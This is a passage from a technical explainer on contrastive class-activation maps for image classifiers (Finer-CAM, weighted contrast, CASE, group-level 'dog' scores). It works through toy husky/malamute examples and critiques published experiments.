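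For classifiers they use cross-entropy, which is $J = -\log p_d$ when the label is $d$. Writing out the softmax gives $J = \log\sum_i e^{z_i} - z_d$, and so

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \sum_i p_i\,\frac{\partial (z_i - z_d)}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The index $i$ in the sum runs over classes. The gradient is an average of the contrasts between each class and the foil, weighted by the probabilities. If the model is nearly certain of class $c$, the other terms are close to zero and only the gradient of $z_c - z_d$ remains.

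The toy classifier is 88% sure of husky, which is already enough. Multiplied by the activations, the loss gradient gives muzzle -0.01, eyes 1.76, ears 0 for the foil malamute, and 5.99, -0.24, 0 for the foil Siamese. The exact logit differences are 0, 2, 0 and 6, 0, 0. The two methods separate when the model is undecided. If it gave husky and malamute half the probability each, the loss map for the foil Siamese would be an even mixture of "Why husky and not Siamese?" and "Why malamute and not Siamese?". (Starting from the probability of the predicted class yields a weighted contrast with all the other classes, as Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"*, confirm.)

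For networks that output a number, Prabhushankar and colleagues use the squared error, and there the foil does much less. If the network gives a photograph the quality score $s$ and the foil is the score $q$, the gradient of $(s-q)^2$ is the ordinary gradient of $s$ multiplied by $2(s-q)$. A different foil rescales this gradient or flips its sign but cannot change its pattern. In their example, the map for "Why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" marks a lighthouse, and the map for "rather than 1?" also marks a cliff and some of the sky. The multiplier is about 2.5 times as large in the second case, and they display the maps without normalising them, so the extra regions may partly be the same map at a higher brightness. (The network scores the picture patch by patch, so the multiplier could also vary between patches.)

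Their evidence on classifiers consists of pictures, in which the maps highlight the snout when contrasting a bull-mastiff with a boxer, and the roof when contrasting a convertible with a coupé. They also computed maps for all 999 possible foils of the bull-mastiff photograph. Most of these maps highlighted the dog's face, which distinguishes a bull-mastiff equally well from a golf ball or a minibus. These maps are correct but hardly differ from the plain, non-contrastive map.

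In their lecture course, Prabhushankar and AlRegib label some contrastive maps as identical to Grad-CAM and others as not interpretable by humans. One map in the second group contrasts a traffic sign with a stop sign and marks the traffic sign's lower left edge. They suggest that no other sign in the data has a straight edge there, so the network can use that edge to rule out a stop sign, even if no driver would.

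### Finer-CAM and partial comparison

Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, subtracts only part of the foil. Its explained score is $z_c - \gamma z_d$, so the weight of each feature map becomes

$$\alpha^{c,d}_k = \alpha^c_k - \gamma\,\alpha^d_k$$

The number $\gamma$ is the comparison strength. At 0 the method is ordinary Grad-CAM, at 1 it explains the log-odds, and the default is 0.6. (The same subtraction works on text prompts in models that match images with text.) For husky against malamute, the toy map at 0.6 is muzzle 1.6, eyes 2, ears 0.4. The eyes are now the brightest region, but the muzzle is still clearly visible. Rearranging the score explains why:

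$$z_c - \gamma z_d = \gamma\,(z_c - z_d) + (1-\gamma)\,z_c$$

At the default strength, the map gives 60% of the weight to "Why husky and not malamute?" and 40% to "Why husky?". Zhang and colleagues present the adjustable strength as flexibility, since a low strength outlines the object and a high one picks out details. But at the default, evidence common to all classes only partly cancels, and 40% of the common shift in weights that Oh and Noh describe remains in Finer-CAM. With the ears at weight 10 for all classes, the toy map becomes 1.6, 2, 4 and is again brightest at the ears. At a strength of 1, it stays at 0, 2, 0.

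Zhang and colleagues chose a strength of 0.6 from masking results on Birds-525, a dataset of 525 bird species. They tried strengths between 0 and 1, and their main score peaked at 0.8. They also looked at a strength of 2, which concentrates the map on still smaller details. On the toy classifier, a strength of 2 gives the muzzle -4, the eyes 2 and the ears -1. The muzzle seems to count against husky only because the malamute evidence is subtracted twice, and the map doesn't show this error because the final ReLU sets negative values to zero.

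By default, Finer-CAM also averages the comparisons with the three most similar classes:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{d}\sum_k \alpha^{c,d}_k A^k\Big)$$

Everything before the ReLU is linear, so this equals a single comparison with the average of the three logits. Comparing with malamutes alone requires turning off the averaging.

Another version of Finer-CAM works without gradients. It builds on Score-CAM, which stretches each feature map to the size of the photograph, multiplies the photograph by it, and feeds the result to the network. The feature map's weight is the class score for this masked photograph minus the class score for a blank image. Finer-CAM also subtracts $\gamma$ times the foil's score for the masked photograph, but it does not subtract the foil's score for a blank image from that score first. This omission shifts every weight by the same amount, so it adds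 to the map a multiple of the sum of all feature maps, which has nothing to do with the contrast.

### The relative drop

Ordinary deletion follows the probability of one class, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this misses the point of a comparison. They propose the relative drop. It masks a fixed share of the brightest pixels and records the probabilities of the predicted class and of the most similar class before ($p$) and after ($p_\star$):

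$$\mathrm{RD} = (p^c - p^c_\star) - (p^d - p^d_\star)$$

In the toy classifier, the plain map is brightest at the muzzle. Masking the muzzle lowers husky from 0.879 to 0.440 and malamute from 0.119 to 0.060, a relative drop of 0.38. The Finer-CAM map is brightest at the eyes. Masking the eyes lowers husky to 0.499 but raises malamute to 0.499, a relative drop of 0.76. The husky probability alone falls more when the muzzle is masked (0.44) than when the eyes are (0.38). The relative drop is therefore the better test of a contrastive map, because it is larger for the region that separates the two classes.

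Relative drop also favours Finer-CAM, because it measures how much the gap between two classes narrows when the marked pixels are removed, and Finer-CAM is designed to find the features that create that gap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that using the second-ranked class as the foil optimises the score directly. Finer-CAM could still score badly, because a map calculated from the last layer's gradients might mark pixels whose removal has no effect. But a higher relative drop only means that a map better explains the choice between the two classes, not that it is more faithful in general.

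### Results on birds and cars

Zhang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a frozen image encoder, CLIP, and applied Finer-CAM to the resulting models. The datasets include Birds-525, CUB-200 (200 bird species) and Cars (196 car models). The table compares Grad-CAM with and without the Finer-CAM change. The last row gives the share of the map's brightness that falls inside a box around the object.

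| Score | Birds-525 | CUB-200 | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drop, 5% masked (higher is better) | 0.174 → 0.192 | 0.101 → 0.112 | 0.055 → 0.060 |
| Relative drop, 10% masked (higher is better) | 0.245 → 0.260 | 0.113 → 0.121 | 0.067 → 0.071 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.079 → 0.076 | 0.024 → 0.024 | 0.024 → 0.024 |
| Brightness inside the box (higher is better) | no boxes | 0.582 → 0.629 | 0.561 → 0.565 |

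The gains in relative drop are small but consistent. With 5% of the pixels masked, the score rises by about a tenth on each of these datasets. Across five datasets, three base methods and two encoders, it rises in 29 of 30 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues overstate the improvement when they call it "much higher". On Birds-525, just replacing Grad-CAM with LayerCAM, another pointwise method, raises the score from 0.174 to 0.186.

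The deletion score barely changes. The improvement on Birds-525 may not be real, since another table in the paper, apparently for the same setting, gives 0.080. With the second encoder, DINOv2, deletion gets slightly worse in 11 of 15 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues reply that deletion ignores the rival class and that a full deletion curve means little for a map of small details. Both replies are fair. The flat result is also to be expected because the method highlights pixels that separate two species, which need not be the ones that most support the first species.

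The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) is favourable to Finer-CAM and concludes that in fine-grained recognition people should often ask why the model chose a class over its closest alternative. It cites the better localisation on CUB-200 and Cars as evidence. But localisation is scored against a box around the whole bird or car, so a map can score well by avoiding the background, whether it highlights a wing or a chest. For Grad-CAM on Cars, the gain in this score is only 0.004.

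A more serious doubt is that the encoders here, CLIP and DINOv2, are vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and repeatedly mix information between all of them. Setpal and Liu do not extend their own maps to transformers because, after this mixing, a position in the last layer no longer corresponds to one place in the picture. If they are right, the published tests of Finer-CAM used networks on which any map of this family is hard to interpret. The relative drop partly addresses this objection because masking acts on the pixels themselves.

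Zhang and colleagues also varied the foil, with 5% of the pixels masked on Birds-525:

| Foil | Deletion | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| None (Grad-CAM) | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| Second-ranked class | 0.079 | 0.198 |
| Third-ranked class | 0.080 | 0.178 |
| Fourth-ranked class | 0.081 | 0.174 |
| Average of three | 0.076 | 0.192 |

Using the fourth-ranked class as the foil gives no improvement over plain Grad-CAM in relative drop. This does not show that the fourth class is a bad foil, because relative drop always measures the gap to the most similar class. A fair test would measure the gap to the fourth class when that class is the foil.

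The separate maps seem informative in the pictures. For an Andean siskin, a small yellow bird, Grad-CAM marks the yellow neck and chest, which the similar species share. Finer-CAM marks the wing in the comparison with the Patagonian sierra finch, the head with the canary, and the back with the bananaquit. When the target class resembles none of the others, Finer-CAM produces roughly the same map as Grad-CAM. It also does not help with many photographs that the classifier mislabels, where Grad-CAM itself highlights large areas away from the object.

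## What if the comparison is with several classes, or with all the others?

When a user has no particular foil in mind, "Why husky?" may mean "Why not any of the other classes?". An ImageNet classifier has 999 others, so a method has to decide how much each of them counts. One common recipe subtracts a weighted average of the other classes' maps. With $M^c$ for the plain map of class $c$ and weights $r_d$ that sum to one, the result is

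$$M^c - \sum_{d \neq c} r_d\,M^d$$

Evidence that raises all logits equally cancels whatever the individual weights are, because they sum to one.

Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?* (2022), compare three choices of weights. Mean contrast gives every other class the same weight. Max contrast puts all the weight on the other class with the highest logit. Weighted contrast, which they propose, weights each other class by its share of the remaining probability, $r_d = p_d/(1-p_c)$. In the toy classifier, the classes other than husky have a total probability of 0.121, of which malamute has 98%, Siamese 1.8% and tabby 0.2%.

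| Contrast | Muzzle | Blue eyes | Pointed ears | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4 | 1.33 | 0 | What sets husky apart from the average other class? |
| Strongest rival | 0 | 2 | 0 | Why husky and not malamute? |
| Weighted | 0.12 | 1.96 | 0 | Why husky and not the others, in proportion to how likely the model finds them? |

The muzzle dominates the mean contrast because two of the three other classes are cats, even though the model gives cats almost no probability. In the weighted contrast, the muzzle still counts 6 against each cat, but the cats together have only 2% of the remaining probability, so they contribute only 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 to the muzzle's score.

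On a classifier of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that mean contrast looks almost the same as Grad-CAM. They partly attribute this to the division by 199, but dividing the sum of 199 maps by 199 gives their average, which is small only if the maps cancel one another. One reason to expect them to cancel is that weight decay tends to shrink the average map of all classes during training. Up to a constant factor, mean contrast is the class's map minus this average, so it may subtract very little.

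The strongest-rival maps of the two leading classes are opposites, since each class is the other's foil. The malamute map in the toy classifier is 0, -2, 0. Neither map depends on the third class. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, the bird's head counts towards both the most likely class, groove-billed ani, and the third most likely, shiny cowbird. The weighted maps show that it counts more towards the cowbird, but the strongest-rival maps don't.

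Weighted contrast also has the drawback of merging several comparisons into one map. If the malamute and the Siamese shared the remaining probability equally, the husky map would be 3, 1, 0. A viewer couldn't tell from this map that the muzzle counts only against the Siamese and the eyes only against the malamute.

### Why the probability already contains the comparison

Weighted contrast doesn't require a separate map for each class. Differentiating the softmax gives

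$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_c} = p_c(1-p_c) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial p_c}{\partial z_d} = -p_c\,p_d \quad (d \neq c)$$

Raising the husky logit raises the probability of husky, and raising any other logit lowers it, more so for likelier classes. By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to the pixels or the feature maps is

$$\nabla p_c = p_c(1-p_c)\,\nabla z_c - p_c\sum_{d\neq c}p_d\,\nabla z_d = p_c(1-p_c)\Big(\nabla z_c - \sum_{d\neq c}\frac{p_d}{1-p_c}\,\nabla z_d\Big)$$

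The term in brackets is the weighted contrast. The factor in front of it is a single positive number for the whole image, so it changes the map's brightness but not its pattern. Someone who explains the probability instead of the logit is therefore asking "Why not the others?", perhaps without knowing it. Wang and Wang warn that popular software mixes up probabilities and logits.

The equivalence holds for methods whose maps are linear in the gradient. These include plain gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, Grad-CAM before its final ReLU, and linear approximation, which works cell by cell like HiResCAM. Each needs only one backward pass from the probability.

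Wang and Wang extend the result to Integrated Gradients and relevance propagation under certain conditions. In a ReLU network without bias terms, Integrated Gradients with a black baseline equals the gradient times the input. This holds for the logits but not for the softmax probabilities, because the other classes' shares of the remaining probability change between the black image and the photograph. The toy classifier has no bias terms, and Integrated Gradients on its husky probability gives 0.30 for the muzzle, 0.33 for the eyes and 0 for the ears, whereas in the weighted contrast the eyes outweigh the muzzle by 16 to 1. The muzzle gains because the path starts where all four classes have a probability of 0.25, so the cats still hold much of the remaining probability. To get the weighted contrast from Integrated Gradients, one has to compute a map for each logit and subtract the other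 classes' maps from the husky's, using the weights at the photograph.

### When the model is almost certain

The factor $p_c(1-p_c)$ is 0.25 at a probability of one half, 0.107 for the toy husky and about 0.0001 at a probability of 0.9999. Rescaling the map restores its brightness, but if the computer rounds $p_c$ to exactly 1, the term for the predicted class vanishes. Explaining the log-odds of the class against all the others avoids the problem:

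$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{d\neq c}e^{z_d}$$

Its gradient is the bracket without the factor.

The map can still be hard to interpret when the model is very confident, because the weights $r_d$ sum to one however small the remaining probability is. If the explained class has a probability of 0.9999, the pattern of the map depends on how the model divides the last 0.0001 among the other classes.

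In their replication, Eriksson and colleagues found that on photographs with one dominant class, the weighted map looks much like the plain one. They mention the vanishing gradient as one explanation, but it scales the whole map by a common factor, which can't change the pattern. Their other two explanations are more convincing. The runner-up is often about as unlikely as many other classes, so many maps are subtracted and they tend to cancel out. Across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, classes with higher logits also had larger gradients, around three to four times larger for a dominant class, so the subtracted maps are faint by comparison.

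### The experiments and their replication

In their first experiment, Wang and Wang shifted the pixels of 50,000 ImageNet photographs slightly up or down, following the sign of each map. On nine networks, the weighted contrast raised the probability of the target class and the accuracy more than the plain gradient or the other two contrasts did. The change in the logit did not correspond to the change in accuracy.

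The mathematics nearly guarantees this outcome. The weighted contrast has the same signs as the gradient of the probability, and when each pixel can change only a tiny amount, changing each one in the direction of its sign raises the probability fastest. The experiment confirms the derivation but provides little evidence about whether the map is a good explanation.

Their second experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned VGG-16 on CUB-200 and four other fine-grained datasets and kept only photographs whose second class had a probability above 0.1. They then blurred everything except the regions that a map marks as positive, or everything except the negative regions, and recorded the relative probability of the two leading classes, $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$ for the first and $p_2/(p_1+p_2)$ for the second. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test on CUB-200. In both studies the untouched photographs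 average about 0.71 for the top class and 0.29 for the runner-up. These are the Grad-CAM results:

| Class explained and regions kept | Plain, original | Weighted, original | Plain, replication | Weighted, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class, positive regions | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Top class, negative regions | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Runner-up, positive regions | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
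| Runner-up, negative regions | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

Keeping the positive regions should raise the relative probability of a class, and keeping the negative ones should lower it. The plain map fails this test for the runner-up, whose relative probability rises in both cases. The weighted map passes in every row. Eriksson and colleagues blurred the same number of pixels for both methods, so the weighted map's advantage does not come from marking a larger area.

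Reproducing the work was harder than these numbers suggest. The original paper printed a faulty equation for limiting the pixel changes. Its lower bound was the smaller of 0 and the pixel value minus the limit, and its upper bound the larger of 1 and the value plus the limit, so the intended limit never took effect. The true limit was also 0.003, not the reported 0.001, as Eriksson and colleagues learned from Wang and Wang. A partial code repository revealed that the VGG-16 used batch normalisation, which the paper had not mentioned. (The replication has a slip of its own: its printed formula for mean contrast leaves out the division by the number of other classes.)

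Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce Wang and Wang's heat maps. Their own maps had much larger negative areas. For plain Grad-CAM, the negative areas were larger than the positive ones in all the pictures they show, whereas Wang and Wang reported the opposite. Eriksson and colleagues suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently, but the original paper doesn't describe its procedure, so the cause is unknown. The numbers in the table depend on where a map changes sign, so it is reassuring that they still agree.

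The advantage of the weighted contrast shrinks on photographs whose second class had a probability below 0.1, which the original tests left out. The top class starts at a probability of 0.985. Keeping the positive regions gives 0.981 with the plain map and 0.979 with the weighted one, while keeping the negative regions gives 0.442 and 0.351, respectively. The weighted contrast therefore helps mostly on photographs whose second class has a probability of at least 0.1.

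### Does the test favour the probability?

Eriksson and colleagues object that the original paper scores every result by class probability, so a method working from the probability will obviously beat the same method working from the logit. This objection is decisive for the pixel-nudging experiment. It is weaker for the blurring experiment, because a gradient predicts the effect of tiny changes and blurring large parts of a photograph is a large change, so the weighted map could have failed there.

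The blurring results are also limited because the table compares the weighted map only with the plain one. They support using some contrast when the model is uncertain, but they don't show that weighting all the classes is better than contrasting the top class with its strongest rival. The strongest-rival contrast is the natural alternative to test because it explains the difference between the two classes' logits, which alone determines their relative probability.

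Eriksson and colleagues value the paper more for its proof than for a new method, since people had explained probabilities before. They also tried the idea on a vision transformer fine-tuned to recognise food. With Grad-CAM, most maps seemed unrelated to the picture, and the few good ones required selecting a layer for each image. Gradient-weighted attention rollout worked better. It multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, weighted by gradients, to trace which patches of the picture influenced the output. In a picture of pad thai and rice, it marked the noodles for one class and the rice for the other, and explaining the probability gave a more detailed map.

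They take this as evidence that the method generalises, but the evidence is only a few pictures. The derivation also doesn't cover rollout, because a product of several gradient-weighted matrices is not linear in the gradient. With rollout, the map computed from the probability may well be useful, but it is not the weighted contrast of the logit maps. Eriksson and colleagues also removed an absolute value from FullGrad, a convolutional method, to make it linear. The resulting maps were entirely negative, and no contrast was visible until they were normalised.

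### Earlier methods and their opposing signals

Before the work on softmax gradients, several methods made their backward pass contrastive by sending a second, opposing signal through the network and subtracting it. How a method builds that signal determines what the class is compared with in the resulting map.

In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) start with a fixed amount of signal at the chosen class. Each unit divides its signal among the units below in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight, and connections with negative weights receive nothing. If the chosen class is "elephant", the contrastive version adds an imaginary "non-elephant" unit, which has the elephant unit's weights with the signs reversed. Its signal travels along the connections that the elephant signal skips. They subtract this signal from the elephant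 signal just below the top layer, so a single pass through the rest of the network is enough.

They tested how often the brightest point falls on a named object when the object is small and other categories are present. With GoogLeNet, the contrastive version raised accuracy from 60.4% to 72.3% on the PASCAL VOC photographs and from 37.1% to 48.3% on COCO. But it also raised the error in drawing a box around a dominant object from 38.7% to 57.0%, because it usually highlights only the object's most distinctive part.

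The "non-elephant" signal is built only from the elephant's own weights, not from those of any other class, so it contrasts evidence for the elephant with evidence against it. The same technique left class activation mapping at 61.9%, because that method already uses negative weights and reversing them only flips the map. The gain for excitation backpropagation therefore seems to come from restoring negative evidence that the method otherwise discards.

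Gu and colleagues got nearly identical maps for zebra and elephant with ordinary relevance propagation. They then tried two opposing signals. One uses the same reversed weights, and the other spreads the target class's score equally over all other classes. With 999 other classes, a close rival such as the malamute gets only about a thousandth of the opposing signal. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their maps for similar classes remain similar.

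They also masked a 9 by 9 patch around each map's brightest pixel and measured the drop in the activation of the correct class. On VGG16 the drop was 0.371 for ordinary relevance propagation, 0.384 with the equal spread and 0.391 with reversed weights. Guided backpropagation had the largest drop, 0.448, even though its maps hardly depend on the class, so the test does not measure class-specific evidence.

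Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, criticise the equal spread and weight each rival by its probability instead. They start the backward pass with $p_c(1-p_c)$ at the target class and $-p_c\,p_d$ at every other class, the same values that Wang and Wang derived three years later. The rest of the pass still follows positive weights only, and this makes a difference. The table shows the toy husky maps before negative values are cut off, without the common factor for the softmax version:

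| Opposing signal in relevance propagation | Muzzle | Blue eyes | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky's own weights, reversed | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Husky's score, spread equally over the others | 2.13 | 0.44 | -2.58 |
| Other classes, weighted by probability | -0.21 | 0.27 | -0.06 |

The reversed weights change nothing because the toy husky has no negative weights. In the last row, the muzzle seems to favour the malamute, although it adds 4 to both logits. This happens because the features of each class share a fixed amount of relevance. The muzzle gets 4/7 of the husky's relevance, which is split among three features, but 4/5 of the malamute's, because the malamute has no eye evidence. Cutting off the negative values hides this error, and the final map correctly shows only the eyes. Wang and Wang think this use of the softmax gradient is not sufficiently justified, and the toy example supports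 them.

Iwana and colleagues nevertheless introduced a better masking test. They explained the second most likely class, so a method could not succeed just by finding the most prominent object, and masked a patch around the brightest pixel in the explanation. Their method lowered the probability of the second class more than any other method did at all five patch sizes. With ordinary relevance propagation, masking the brightest pixel raised that probability, presumably because the pixel lay on the object of the top class. Their method does poorly when the target fills the whole picture or is only a minor part of it.

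### CASE: projection instead of subtraction

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, uses as foils the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target on a validation set. For a given target class, these foils are the same for every photograph. A map for "husky" therefore explains why the model predicted husky rather than the breeds it usually confuses with huskies, even if the runner-up on that photograph is something else.

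The method averages the gradients of the three foils and removes that direction from the gradient of the target class. With $g_c$ for the target's gradient at the last convolutional layer and $\bar g$ for the average,

$$g_c^{\perp} = g_c - \lambda\,\bar g \qquad\text{where}\qquad \lambda = \frac{\langle g_c, \bar g\rangle}{\lVert\bar g\rVert^2}$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and adds up the results. The rest works as in Grad-CAM.

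CASE resembles Finer-CAM with a comparison strength $\lambda$ determined by the two gradients. When the malamute is the only foil, $\lambda$ happens to be 1 and the toy husky map is 0, 2, 0, which equals the logit difference. With the tabby as the foil, $\lambda$ is -0.5, so CASE adds half of the tabby gradient instead of subtracting it, and the map becomes 3, 2, 1.5 rather than the correct 6, 2, 0. Classes that a model often confuses probably have gradients pointing in similar directions, so a negative $\lambda$ should be uncommon. But removing similarity between gradients is not generally the same as explaining the odds between classes.

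When Williamson and colleagues masked the brightest 5% of pixels, the model's confidence fell by these average amounts:

| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 0.205 | 0.116 | 0.141 | 0.132 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.192 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.187 | 0.124 | 0.140 | 0.102 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.170 | 0.114 | 0.134 | 0.135 |
| LayerCAM | 0.169 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.154 |
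| Score-CAM | 0.206 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.147 |

In 15 of the 20 comparisons with CASE, the difference is not statistically significant. CASE does significantly better than Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM on ConvNeXt and than Grad-CAM++ on VGG. It does significantly worse than LayerCAM and Score-CAM on VGG. (Williamson and colleagues write that Grad-CAM++ also beats CASE on VGG, but their own figures show the reverse.) They explain the losses by saying that masking evidence shared between classes can reduce confidence more than masking distinctive evidence. That is plausible, but like ordinary deletion, the test doesn't take the rival class into account, so it can't show whether CASE has found what separates the two classes.

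### Is low overlap automatic?

The main evidence for CASE is the overlap test on the two leading classes. CASE is the only one of the six methods to pass on all four networks, and it still passes at DenseNet's final normalisation layer. But a method that subtracts rivals could pass this test by construction. With the strongest-rival contrast, the two classes' maps are exact opposites, so after a ReLU no region can be bright in both. The overlap is then zero whether or not the maps are faithful.

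Projection has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose that the two leading classes, $c$ and $d$, are each other's only foil. Working out the inner product of the two projected gradients gives

$$\cos\big(g_c^{\perp}, g_d^{\perp}\big) = -\cos\big(g_c, g_d\big)$$

The cosine is 1 for gradients that point the same way and -1 for opposite ones. If the original gradients have a cosine of 0.9, the projected ones have a cosine of -0.9. So the more alike two classes are, the more different the method makes their maps.

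In the experiments the effect is weaker, because CASE averages three foils and the runner-up may not be among them. Still, the top two classes for a photograph are often classes the model confuses, so part of the low overlap is probably automatic. Williamson and colleagues found that using one, three, five or ten foils made little difference to the overlap, and concluded that a few are enough. The same result would appear if the projection produced most of the separation. Repeating the test with randomly chosen foils would help distinguish the two explanations.

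The toy classifier shows that a method can pass the test with a wrong map. When husky and malamute are each other's foils, the CASE map for husky is 0, 2, 0 and the one for malamute is 1.78, -1.11, 0.44. The husky map is brightest at the eyes and the malamute map at the muzzle, so their brightest regions don't overlap. But the muzzle doesn't distinguish a malamute from a husky, since removing it leaves the odds between the two breeds unchanged.

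## How can a map explain a broad category, or the step from the broad category to the narrow label?

Every map so far has explained a single narrow class, such as husky, even when the comparison involved many others. Explaining a broad category such as "dog" is harder, because an ordinary ImageNet classifier has an output for each breed but none for "dog". *ImageNet 10K Dataset*, a web page from the French computing institute Inria, reports that the 2010 version of ImageNet has a category tree with 1,676 nodes. The 1,000 classes are the leaves, so the 676 broader categories have no output of their own. A map for one of these categories requires a score built from the classes underneath it.

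### Three ways to build a "dog" score

For a group $G$ of classes, one can add the logits, take the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, or add the probabilities:

$$S_G = \sum_{c\in G} z_c \qquad\qquad z_G = \log\sum_{c\in G} e^{z_c} \qquad\qquad P_G = \sum_{c\in G} p_c$$

The first is the group formula of Elisha and colleagues when the scores are logits. The other two come from *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification*, a 2023 paper by Xie, Li and colleagues that treats a group as one compound class with logit $z_G$ and probability $P_G$. If a single output with logit $z_G$ replaced all the dog outputs, softmax would give it exactly the probability $P_G$, so "group logit" is an apt name for $z_G$.

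In the toy classifier, the gradient times the activation gives these maps for "dog":

| Dog score | Muzzle | Blue eyes | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Group logit | 4 | 1.76 | 1 |
| Summed probability, without its common factor | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Explaining the sum of the breeds' logits means adding the husky and malamute maps. The sum counts every breed equally, including breeds to which the model gives almost no probability. If an unlikely breed's logit rose by 5 while the husky's fell by 2, the sum would rise by 3 even though the dog category had become less probable.

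The group logit avoids this. Its gradient is an average over the breeds, weighted by each breed's share of the dog probability:

$$\nabla z_G = \sum_{c\in G} q_c\,\nabla z_c \qquad\text{with}\qquad q_c = \frac{p_c}{P_G}$$

The husky has 88% of the dog probability, so the eyes score 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. But the ears still score 1, even though they raise the cat logits as much as the dog logits.

The summed probability removes the ears as well. Writing $z_{\text{rest}}$ for the group logit of all the classes outside the group,

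$$\nabla P_G = P_G(1-P_G)\,\big(\nabla z_G - \nabla z_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

The term in brackets is the gradient of the log-odds of dog against everything else. In the toy example, the other classes are all cats, and the map is (4, 1.76, 1) minus (-2, 1.76, 1), which equals (6, 0, 0). The eyes cancel because the Siamese's share of the cat probability equals the husky's share of the dog probability. The factor in front is about 0.0025 because the model assigns dog a probability of 99.75%.

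Elisha and colleagues classify "Why dog?" as a question without a foil. That is accurate for maps of the sum of logits or the group logit. But a map of the summed probability already contrasts dog with all non-dog classes, just as a map of the husky probability contrasts husky with all other classes.

The foil can change the map a great deal. Suppose the toy classifier had a fifth class, wolf, with the same weights as the malamute. Wolf would then be by far the most likely class outside the group, and the map of the dog probability would become (0.12, 1.73, 0). This map marks the blue eyes because they distinguish this animal from a wolf. That is a correct answer to "Why dog and not anything else?", but a viewer could easily conclude that dogs in general have blue eyes. Elisha and colleagues expect a group map to emphasise general dog features. The group logit is better for that purpose because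 its map stays at (4, 1.76, 1) whatever the other classes are.

### Models that do have a "dog" output

One can also train a classifier on broad labels. *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, from the manual of the robustness software library, describes how to merge ImageNet classes into broader ones using WordNet, a database of English words that arranges nouns from general to specific. A network trained on the merged classes has a logit for "dog", which ordinary Grad-CAM can explain.

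However, the resulting map describes the new network. A network trained only to distinguish dogs from cats doesn't need to learn the difference between a husky and a malamute, and it may rely on different features than the breed classifier does. Its map therefore can't explain why the breed classifier's output falls under "dog".

*DiffCAM* (2025) compares the picture with a set of reference examples instead of with other classes, so it needs no group score. It motivates this with an example of students who pass or fail based on their reading and writing scores, where writing affects the outcome more. For one student who fails, methods like Grad-CAM attribute the failure to writing, even though this student writes as well as the average student who passes. Comparing the student with those who passed would attribute the failure to reading. For "Why husky and not some other dog?", the reference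 set could be photographs of other dogs, but the map would then depend on which photographs someone collects.

### How WordNet supplies the groups

Elisha and colleagues use WordNet to group the 1,000 ImageNet classes. If a class already belongs to a WordNet category with at least five classes, it joins that group. Otherwise, they merge it with neighbouring groups until the result has at least five classes. They name the merged group after its single common parent category if it has one, and otherwise combine the names of its parts.

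Their example is a group named "car" with ten classes: sports car, racer, Model T, minivan, limousine, jeep, convertible, cab, beach wagon and ambulance. "Why car?" is a natural question. A group with a strung-together name is less useful, because people rarely ask about a category they have no word for. The minimum of five also forces some dissimilar classes into the same group. A sports car is hard to tell from a convertible, but few people would need to know why it is not an ambulance.

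WordNet doesn't always determine the group, either. According to Inria, a node in the ImageNet tree can have up to three parents, so for some classes someone has to choose which broader category to use.

### Logits should not be summed in a contrast

The class-against-group formula of Elisha and colleagues subtracts the scores of the other members without dividing by their number. If the scores are logits, this causes a problem that the toy classifier with its two dogs hides. A piece of evidence that adds $s$ to the logit of A and to each of $n$ other members contributes

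$$s - n\,s = (1-n)\,s$$

With one other member, this is zero, as it should be. For a sports car against the nine other cars, it is $-8s$, so wheels, which presumably support all ten classes about equally, would appear to be strong evidence against a sports car.

To see the effect on a map, suppose that the toy classifier had nine other breeds, each with the malamute's weights:

| Score for "Why husky and not some other dog?" | Muzzle | Blue eyes | Pointed ears |
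|---|---|---|---|
| Husky logit minus the sum of the nine | -32 | 2 | -8 |
| Husky logit minus the average of the nine | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Husky logit minus the group logit of the nine | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The eyes still have the highest value in the first row, so someone who looks only at the brightest spot would get the right answer. But an empty patch of background, with a value of 0, now ranks above the muzzle. If software rescales the map so that the lowest value is black and the highest is white, the background is 94% as bright as the eyes.

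The top of the ranking can also be wrong. A feature that adds 4 to the husky logit and 1 to each of the nine others favours the husky over all of them, but subtracting the sum of the others gives it a value of 4 − 9 = −5. Subtracting their average instead gives 4 − 1 = 3.

The same happens when the two groups differ in size. In "Why car and not truck?", with ten cars and five trucks, evidence common to all fifteen classes counts five times instead of cancelling. The toy example has two dogs and two cats, so the sums work there and give (12, 0, 0), twice the difference of the averages.

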